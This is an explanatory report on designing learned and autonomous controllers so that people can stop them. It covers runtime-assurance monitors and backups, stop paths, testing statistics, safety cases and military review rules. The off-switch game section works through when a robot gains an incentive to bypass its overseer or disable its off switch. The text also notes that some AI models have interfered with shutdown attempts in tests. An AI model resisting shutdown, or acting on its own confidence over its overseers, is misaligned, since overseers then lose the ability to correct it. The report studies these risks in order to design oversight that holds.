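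A supplier should not be able to disable a fielded weapon by itself, but it should have to report dangerous faults at once, and the government should have to respond within a fixed time. The memorandum requires neither the report nor the response. Civilian purchasing rules come closer to requiring the report. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes a clause, in effect since 19 October, that requires suppliers of certain language models to notify the government of incidents and model changes. For weapons, the two sides could also agree beforehand on a reduced mode to use while they investigate a fault. A turret with doubtful targeting software could go back to needing a person's approval for every shot, provided that the person can see the target without relying on that software.

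## Designing around a learned controller

A learned controller can fail while it is still online. Its heartbeat signal still arrives every second and its commands are correctly formatted, but the commands no longer make sense for the machine. If the controller is a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text), it may also produce a fluent explanation for each command.

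Conventional software can also give wrong commands on time, but an engineer can read its rules and work out which inputs will produce them. A trained model consists of numbers set during training, so engineers learn how it behaves mostly by testing it. It may pass thousands of trials and then respond absurdly to an input unlike anything in its training data.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries, describes two such failures. A model can drift, becoming less accurate as plant conditions diverge from those in its training data. It can also hallucinate, producing a plausible but false answer.

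Checking what a command would do is more useful than checking its format. The reactor's batch gives off 200 kilowatts. If the cooling water can warm by at most 20 degrees, removing that heat takes about 2.4 kilograms of water a second. An order for 1 kilogram a second is within the valve's range, so a simple limit would accept it. A heat calculation shows, before the thermometer reading rises, that the batch would warm by at least 0.7 degrees a minute. A monitor can also count reversals. Ten opposite orders to one valve within a minute are a bad sign in a process that changes slowly, even if each order is acceptable by itself.

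### A monitor, a backup and a switch

Designers can ask only whether the machine would still be recoverable after a command, without judging whether the command is sensible. Runtime assurance applies this idea by having a simple, checked monitor take over from a complex controller before the machine crosses a safety limit.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that checks each command the complex controller proposes. If a backup controller could still keep the machine safe after the command went ahead, the monitor passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise, the backup takes control. Engineers call this version of run time assurance, which switches between two controllers, a Simplex architecture.

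The monitor does not depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can retrain it without repeating the safety proof. Hobbs and colleagues still want some evidence that the complex controller is safe on its own.

A second copy of the same model would be a poor backup. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicate learned components remain vulnerable to shared design faults, much as both of Ariane 5's units failed on the same number. The backup should be simple and also different from the main controller. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

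The backup also has to bring the machine to a safe state. For a spacecraft, that means an orbit that will not take it back towards whatever it was avoiding.

### Where to put the boundary

A car half a metre from a wall at 160 kilometres an hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The switching boundary therefore has to be far enough from the wall for the backup to succeed:

Distance needed = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

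Suppose a vehicle travels at 15 metres a second and can slow by 5 metres a second every second. The monitor and brakes together take half a second to respond. The vehicle covers 7.5 metres before the brakes act and another 22.5 while braking, so the boundary is 30 metres from the wall. On a wet surface, where the vehicle brakes half as hard, the boundary is 52.5 metres from the wall.

| Speed | Distance needed, dry surface | Distance needed, wet surface |
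|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5 m | 7.5 m |
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 52.5 m |
| 30 m/s | 105 m | 195 m |

Even on a dry surface, 30 metres is too short if the learned controller is accelerating the vehicle when the monitor intervenes. If the vehicle accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, it reaches 16.5 metres per second before the brakes act and needs about 35 metres to stop. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 2 metres, the boundary moves to 37 metres. Designers must set the boundary for the worst command the learned controller could give during the delay, because the monitor is there to protect against such commands.

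For a simple machine, as in this case, engineers can calculate all the recoverable conditions in advance. For a complicated one, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup's manoeuvre and switch when the simulated path comes too close to a limit. Repeated simulation works better in changing surroundings, but small errors matter more as the manoeuvre gets longer.

The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control to the learned controller. If it does so as soon as the vehicle is back within its limits, the learned controller may steer the vehicle toward the wall again, and the brakes will go on and off rapidly. Designers can prevent this by keeping the backup in charge until the vehicle has stopped or an operator has checked it.

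Another option is a filter that changes each command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues expect filters to give smoother control than switching but to need more computation. However, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists rapid back-and-forth control as a drawback of filters, so designers should test for it with either approach. The paper's design switches between several backups, which gives the learned controller more room to work in, and it stayed safe in tests with deliberately introduced faults.

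Proving in advance that a backup is safe can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the machine is running. In its case study, these checks prevented collisions among simulated F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

Runtime assurance works only for limits that the monitor can measure. A simple circuit can detect when a turret is pointing outside its arc or has fired too many rounds, but it cannot distinguish a soldier from a medic. If the monitor uses a learned model to recognise people, the system's safety again depends on a learned model. Runtime assurance can therefore limit where, when and how much a turret fires, but it cannot ensure that the turret fires at the right target.

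### Automatic recovery on fighter jets

The best-known runtime assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), monitors human pilots rather than a learned controller. It entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. It predicts the jet's recovery path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path is about to meet the ground or a buffer above it, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

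In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, while an instructor in another jet called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin developed Auto GCAS with the Air Force and NASA. The company's web page *Auto GCAS*, which seems to date from about 2019, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli branch recently gave the same numbers as a minimum, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) ("Israeli F-16s to get American ground-collision avoidance system"). The total may therefore be out of date, and it would be unwise to calculate a yearly rate from it.

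Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. Together, the figures suggest that Auto GCAS could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, though the 98% is a developer's estimate of what the system can do. The F-35 began receiving the system in 2019, and the US Navy plans to install it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

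Preventing collisions was the third priority in the design, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so. In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out how late the system could act. The developers then decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left, during which a jet at 400 knots covers about 300 metres.

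The system should not act when equipment it depends on has failed, because bad navigation data could make it roll the wrong way and pull the jet into the ground. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) describes a crash in Michigan in December 2020, when an F-16 pilot became disoriented at night in cloud and dived into a forest at over 600 knots. At 7,500 feet, an immediate hard pull-up would have taken about 2,000 feet of altitude. The jet had no Auto GCAS, only a function that warns the pilot about the ground. That function gave no warning because it depended on a radar altimeter under the fuselage, which could not measure height at such steep angles.

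Auto GCAS might not have saved this pilot either, because it needs precise navigation data. The jet had no satellite navigation, and a few minutes before the crash the pilot had said he was switching off the inertial navigation system to try realigning it. A monitor for a learned controller has the same weakness if it relies on the same sensors as the controller.

### Google's cooling controller

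In 2018 Google let a learned controller run the cooling at several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. The system then chose the most efficient action that met its safety constraints (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

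The system discarded low-confidence actions, then compared the rest with limits that the operators had set. The chosen action went from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own limits before carrying it out. If the learned controller broke a safety constraint, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time, without a sudden change in the equipment's settings.

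The average energy saving rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that an earlier version, which only made recommendations for staff to carry out by hand, saved around 40% of cooling energy. The figures may not be directly comparable, but Gamble and Gao acknowledge that they gave up some savings by keeping the autonomous version within a narrower range for safety.

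The local check is the most valuable part of this design because it still works if the cloud system fails or is tampered with. Cooling a building also leaves more time to correct mistakes than cooling the reactor does. Without coolant, the reactor's batch would warm by more than 6 degrees in five minutes, so a similar controller there could adjust targets every five minutes but would have to leave the valve to a faster local controller. Gamble and Gao describe how the system returns to conventional control, but they don't report how often it had to.

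### Falling back in an industrial plant

Learned controllers have since reached larger plants. In 2025 the Japanese company Yokogawa announced that several of its AI agents were helping to control an Aramco gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Such announcements tend to focus on savings, so outsiders can seldom judge how well a plant would handle a return to conventional control.

Most AI in industrial plants probably has a smaller role. CISA and its partners describe models that detect early signs of equipment faults or predict when a machine will need maintenance. If such a model fails, staff can ignore it and return to their normal inspection schedule. The agencies describe language models mainly as tools for business offices, away from the machinery, and conclude that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant.

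The agencies' advice, published in December 2025, is voluntary. They first ask owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job. NSA (2025) summarises this as using AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. Where AI does influence a process, the agencies want a person involved in critical decisions and want AI to have little active control without human involvement. They also want a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds that determine when to do so.

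Human approval suits a model that predicts a generator failure 30 days ahead, but it is much weaker protection when a fault develops in seconds. The agencies warn that problems with AI in active control can escalate before operators notice them.

Returning to conventional control works only if the conventional controller can handle the plant's condition at the handover. Suppose the reactor's learned controller has shut off the coolant, and the conventional one needs two minutes to restore it. The reaction speeds up as the batch warms, so a batch at 85 degrees would reach about 89 in that time, just below the 90 degrees at which the separate safety system trips. A batch at 87 would pass 91, so the handover should happen at 85 or below. The owners also have to keep the conventional controller's settings up to date, and could run the plant on it for one shift a month to check that it still works.

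The agencies also recommend monitoring for drift. Suppose a model predicts the batch's temperature ten minutes ahead, with an average error of half a degree when it enters service. The owners might investigate when the error reaches 1 degree and return to conventional control at 2. They should always compare the error with the original half degree, because an error that grows by 5% a month never looks much worse than it did the month before, but passes 2 degrees in less than two and a half years.

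### The stop button in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

Halting the model alone would not make the reactor safe if the coolant valve was nearly shut. A useful stop button would also open the valve or start the conventional controller.

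High-risk systems include AI safety components in road traffic, in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and in certain regulated products, including some machinery. The original law applied Article 14 to traffic and utility systems from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the dates under discussion became 2 December 2027 for traffic and utilities and 2 August 2028 for products. Owners should check the amended law before relying on either set of dates.

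The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 therefore does not require a stop button for the turret's learned controller, although a mistake by that controller could kill people sooner than a mistake by a controller in a heating plant.

### The off-switch game

An off switch helps only if the machine lets people use it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that maximises some measure of value has a reason to leave its off switch alone. A machine that is certain of its goal usually has a reason to disable the switch, because it cannot achieve that goal once it is off.

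In the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise value for a human but is unsure what the human values. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

Suppose the robot estimates that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A perfect human overseer would allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting for the overseer's decision is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because the overseer's decision carries information the robot lacks.

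Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong choice 40% of the time. The overseer approves only 60% of good actions, which adds 4.8, and lets through 40% of bad ones, which subtracts 1.6. Waiting is now worth 3.2, less than the 4 from acting at once, so the robot no longer has an incentive to defer. Waiting and acting at once are worth the same when the overseer errs a third of the time.

| Robot's choice | Average value |
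|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for an overseer who errs 40% of the time | 3.2 |
| Act at once | 4 |
| Wait for a perfect overseer | 8 |

Confidence also weakens the robot's incentive to wait for its overseer. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting for a perfect overseer is worth 9.9. Waiting becomes the worse choice if the overseer errs just over 2% of the time. This is worrying for learned controllers, which can be confident and wrong, because a robot that had no doubt about a serious mistake would have the least reason to accept correction.

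A robot may sometimes be right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach. In their model, people err less often when more is at stake, which is a more favourable assumption about the overseer than a flat 40% error rate. If the overseer blocked 27% of the good actions but allowed only 12% of the bad ones, waiting would be worth about 5.4 and the robot would still defer.

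*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and criticises the original assumptions about both as unrealistic. But even this version assumes a robot that is trying to serve its overseer. Engineers cannot assume that training has given a real controller that goal, or that its estimates of human error are accurate. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

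### Keeping the model out of the stop path

A stop function should work whatever the model calculates, so the stop path (everything between the person or monitor that orders a stop and the device that carries it out) should not run through the model. This applies even though a machine that is uncertain about its goals may be easier to correct.

The turret's "cease fire" order should directly open a relay in the firing circuit, as in the separate shutdown hardware described earlier. The learned controller should not be able to hold the reactor's feed valve open. If the controller runs in the cloud, local equipment should be able to reject its commands and disconnect it. The controller should also not have permission to change the monitor's limits, extend its own authority or restart itself after a stop.

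A model can also become part of the stop path in less obvious ways. If an operator types "stop the feed" to an AI assistant, the assistant has to interpret the words and send the right command, so a dedicated button is safer. If a learned model screens the alarms, it may filter out the one that would have made somebody press the button. Designers can look for these dependencies by assuming that every model output is the worst possible one, then checking whether the stop order still gets through.

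## Testing the design and judging it acceptable

A stop path that looks sound on a drawing may still contain a reversed wire or a timer set to the wrong value. Testers look for such mistakes starting with cheap trials of a computer model and ending with expensive trials of the whole machine and its crew.

### From simulation to ordinary crews

Simulation comes first because engineers can run thousands of cases overnight. They could cut the turret's simulated link at every hundredth of a second during a burst and check that the gun always stops. But a simulation contains only the faults that somebody programmed into it, so it will not reveal that a real relay has welded shut. Connecting real equipment makes the simulation more useful. The Ariane 5 inquiry found that a ground test supplying the measuring units with the new rocket's expected trajectory would have exposed the fatal error.

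In fault injection, testers cause faults on purpose. They might freeze the turret's main program but leave its heartbeat running, delay a permission until after a "cease fire", or bridge a relay's contacts to imitate welded ones. They then check whether the machine detects each fault and measure how long it takes to respond. This exercises fallback software that otherwise rarely runs. However, testers can inject only the faults they have thought of, and they don't learn how often those faults occur in service.

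Cutting real links and power often reveals unexpected behaviour. A power supply may keep the turret's computer running for half a second after another circuit has lost power, and a drop in battery voltage may reset one circuit but not another. At Fukushima, the order in which circuits lost power determined the final positions of the condenser valves. Testers should therefore cut the power suddenly in some trials and lower the voltage slowly in others. They also need a real jammer, because a jammed receiver may pick up fragments of messages that an unplugged one would not.

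A full shutdown trial tests the whole chain under working conditions. For example, testers close a valve against full pressure, or cut the turret's link while it is firing live rounds into an earth bank. Such trials catch faults in how parts work together, like those in the Deepwater Horizon's untested deadman system, but they are expensive and therefore rare. They can also be dangerous. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started.

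Ordinary crew members should take part in the drills, because the developers know the machine too well. A good drill takes place at night, without warning and with one instrument giving a false reading, and the testers record the slowest response as well as the average. Drills can expose a misleading control, such as the Patriot "ready" switch that fired a missile, but they can't reproduce the fear of a real attack.

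After each software change, engineers should rerun the earlier tests, which can be automated, and add tests for whatever the change introduced. They need to run these tests as well as read the new code, because a change that looks harmless can slow the stop command. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, under which developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.

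### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the turret passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. For large n it is very close to:

Upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit | Time needed at 10 minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
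| 20 | About 1 in 7 | 3 hours |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 hours |

Drills with 20 crews prove little about rare mistakes, even if every crew succeeds. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in those trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1 in 630, and the testers would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring that limit back down to 1 in 1,000.

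Machines that meet the requirement often fail this test. A turret that fails once in 3,000 attempts on average has a third of the permitted failure rate, but it still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. Its developers will be tempted to blame the test equipment and restart the count, but restarting makes the calculation meaningless. The testers should decide what counts as a failure before the trials begin.

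The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 trials consist of 30 combinations of weather and jamming repeated 100 times each, and the outcome depends only on the combination, they count as only 30 trials. The limit is then about 1 in 10.

Strictly, new software resets the test count to zero. Engineers can keep the old results only if they can show that the change does not affect the function they tested. That is easy for a new map display with no connection to the firing circuit, but impossible for a new permission timer. Keeping the stop path separate from everything else therefore also avoids a lot of repeat testing.

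An enemy weakens the inference further, because the formula assumes that future events will resemble the trials. Suppose a jamming pattern that the testers never tried defeats the turret one time in five. The turret could pass all 3,000 trials, and an enemy who discovered the pattern would use it in every attack. A weapon that keeps learning after deployment adds to the problem. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that certification describes a system at one moment, and that an enemy can use camouflage and deception to influence how an adaptive system changes afterwards.

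### Proof, field data and independent review

A proof can cover cases that nobody tested. If the turret's firing circuit has three switches in series, there are only eight combinations of open and closed, and an engineer can check that current flows only when all three are closed. For software, engineers can sometimes prove that no sequence of messages, including attacks nobody has devised yet, will extend a permission past its limit. But the proof applies to a description of the machine, so it no longer covers the machine if a fault, such as a relay welding shut, makes that description wrong.

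Field data come from real machines in real conditions. If 100 turrets each lose their link twice a week, they provide 10,400 trials a year, and a year without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 in 3,500. This works only if every turret records when it lost contact and when it stopped firing, and somebody reviews the records. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, though some of the projects were at an early stage.

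Independent reviewers can question assumptions that the whole design team shares, as long as their careers don't depend on approving the machine. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the US Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would create a command for autonomous systems with its own operational test authority. The command would probably get tests done faster, but reviewers may be less independent because the command would be testing weapons it wanted to use.

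### A safety case for the turret

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in an argument for a claim about a machine in a particular setting. Its main benefit is that a critic can see which evidence is meant to support which part of the claim.

Suppose the claim is "this turret stops firing within one second of losing its controller". The console renews permission to fire through a buried cable every 0.2 seconds, and a timer in the firing circuit expires 0.6 seconds after the last renewal. The relays then take 0.05 seconds to open, and a round already moving through the gun may leave up to 0.1 seconds later. The total is at most 0.75 seconds, which is 0.25 seconds under the limit.

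| Part of the claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the controller stops the renewals | The console sends them only while the controller is working | 3,000 trials in which testers unplugged the cable |
| The timer expires within 0.6 seconds | It is separate from the turret's computer, which cannot extend it | Proof of the timer's logic, and measurements |
| The gun stops within another 0.15 seconds | Either of two relays can cut the current | High-speed recordings, and a check of each relay before every watch |
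| Nothing else can fire the gun | All firing current passes through the relays | Wiring inspection, and fault injection with the computer ordering fire |

The first row is the weakest because all 3,000 trials tested an unplugged cable, and none tested a console program that has frozen but keeps sending renewals. The controller also includes the operator. If an explosion kills the operator but spares the console, the renewals continue and the gun can keep firing indefinitely.

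One remedy is to send renewals only while the operator holds a three-position switch halfway down. Letting go stops the renewals, and so does clenching the hand, as people may do in a panic or during an electric shock. Industrial robots have similar switches on their hand-held controls. The team would still have to deliberately freeze the console program and confirm that the renewals stop. It should also replace "losing its controller" in its claim with the specific losses it has tested, so that the turret's owners know which losses the claim doesn't cover.

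The last row also has a gap, because after a long burst, barrel heat can set off a round left in the chamber without any firing current. A gun that leaves its chamber empty between bursts avoids this.

A safety case can also become a formality when everybody already believes the system is safe. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. A system's owners could guard against this by paying a separate team to find the weakest step in the safety argument and try to disprove it.

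### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American directive on autonomous weapons, which the White House ordered revised in June, has rules on testing but does not mention safety cases. The Department of Defense requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the military buys it, to undergo realistic tests against enemies who adapt. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that they can quickly reprogram any AI in the weapon.

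After the first round of operational testing, further software changes need testing to ensure they have not degraded critical safety features. Testers also have to identify any new "operating states". The turret's states might be safe, armed, firing and out of contact. A "state transition matrix" shows which state can follow which. For example, the turret might go from out of contact to armed only after receiving new permission.

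The Pentagon's director of operational testing requires separate tests for each new or revised state, but says only that a change to the matrix "may require" new tests of the whole system. The weaker wording for the matrix is a mistake. An update that let the turret arm itself as soon as the link returned would add no new state but would be one of the most dangerous changes anyone could make.

The senior review is in addition to this testing. Before development, the three officials check that the design allows human judgement over the use of force and that the plans for testing are adequate. Before the weapon enters service, they check the test results, the training, the legal review and the arrangements for monitoring it in use. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials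 approved.

Semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defences against equipment and certain non-lethal weapons are exempt from the senior review, but they still have to pass the tests. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980 and has an automatic mode for attacks too large for its operator to handle.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need". The waiver doesn't cover the testing rules, but the directive doesn't define urgent need or set an expiry date. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders have little way of knowing how often officials use the waiver. The department can also rewrite its own directive. The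 *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill (Coons and Reed, 2026), would put requirements for review and verification into law.

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 version of the directive, argues that the senior review is not an undue burden because it is a checklist of requirements that any weapon should be able to meet. He adds that the review can make troops more willing to trust a new weapon.

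### The counter-drone memorandum

Other approvals have come under more pressure. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the use of counter-drone systems. Many of these systems defend against equipment under human supervision, so they probably already skip the senior review. This makes the ordinary weapons safety review more important.

The memorandum bars the armed services from repeating a safety review that a system has already passed in the same configuration and use case, unless an important change has added a new risk, according to a Pentagon statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. If tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. ExecutiveGov reports that operators can then use a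 system while others complete the longer-term documentation. If an official has not acted on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. The Pentagon statement says the memorandum does not authorise any compromise of safety.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy, dated 5 November, of the counter-drone guidance. The changes described in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) concern which lawyers handle the legal reviews and do not affect the safety rules.

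The argument for approving defences quickly is that people can also be harmed while they wait for protection. In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general sent military leaders an advisory, *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, about gaps in protecting American bases from drones. Suppose 100 unprotected bases each have a 2% chance a year of a damaging drone attack. During a six-month delay, they would suffer one such attack on average. The delay adds little safety if it comes from a second service repeating the first one's tests on an identical machine.

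The case for caution is that "identical" is hard to judge. A counter-drone system may receive new recognition software every week. If each update has a 1% chance of breaking a safety feature and nobody retests, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the 26 updates in six months will break one. Senator Gallego had already asked in June how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if any revision of the directive compressed testing.

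A weapon that works perfectly can also be dangerous in a new setting. In February 2026, US border officers at Fort Bliss, Texas, fired a laser borrowed from the Pentagon at metallic party balloons, which they mistook for drug cartels' drones. Nobody had coordinated the laser's use with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then closed the airspace around El Paso's airport, as The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* reports. A safety review of the laser on an army range would not have caught this problem, because it arose from the new use. Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, describes a later agreement that brings the FAA into safety risk assessments of counter-drone systems.

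The ban on repeated reviews seems reasonable when the software, kind of site and crew training are the same. Interim approvals are also defensible if they expire automatically and limit where the weapon may fire. The memorandum's incentives are more worrying, because an official who refuses a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force, but none of the published terms requires this of an official who approves one.

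### Accidents that no test predicts

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people test them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before anyone can intervene.

His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the reactor's condition and cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was minor by itself, and nobody had practised for the combination.

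Counting the possible combinations of failures supports Perrow's point about tests. A machine with 50 parts has 1,225 pairs of parts that could fail together and 19,600 groups of three. At ten minutes a trial, testing every group of three once would take more than 3,000 hours, even if the order of the failures and the weather stayed the same. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds more combinations. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons but could tolerate and improve chemical plants and airliners.

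Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, responded to Perrow by studying organisations that run hazardous systems with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Perrow thought that tight coupling required strict central control while complexity required local freedom, and that no organisation could provide both. The Berkeley group found that carriers switch between central control and local freedom. Crews follow the hierarchy in routine work, but on a busy flight deck even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

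The US submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is perhaps the strongest evidence for this reply. The Navy set it up after USS Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. The programme covers the parts that keep the sea out and those that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. Engineers need recorded evidence for each part, and technical and safety authorities outside the project can refuse certification.

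The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It has lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine since; the Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified. By the 3/n rule, 63 years without such a loss put the upper limit on the loss rate at one every 21 years. That is at least a sevenfold improvement, though better technology and changes in the size of the fleet may explain part of it. The record is not enough to refute Perrow, because a system that has a disaster once a century on average could easily go 63 years without one.

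Paul Scharre applied both theories to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) and his book *Army of None* (2018). He accepts that disciplined organisations can make accidents rarer, but doubts that they can eliminate accidents in weapons that fight without supervision. Reliable organisations depend on people who notice something odd and adapt, and an autonomous weapon removes those people from the decision. Submarine crews can also practise in the same sea every day, whereas an army meets its enemy's real tactics only in war.

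Scharre asks how much damage a weapon could do before somebody regains control. A turret that fires 600 rounds a minute from a 200-round magazine can empty it in 20 seconds. If a supervisor stops it after six seconds, it will have fired 60 rounds. Loading only 50 rounds sets a lower limit that holds even if the supervisor doesn't act. If 100 turrets run the same faulty software, they may all start firing at once, and each supervisor will face a failure that no crew has seen before.
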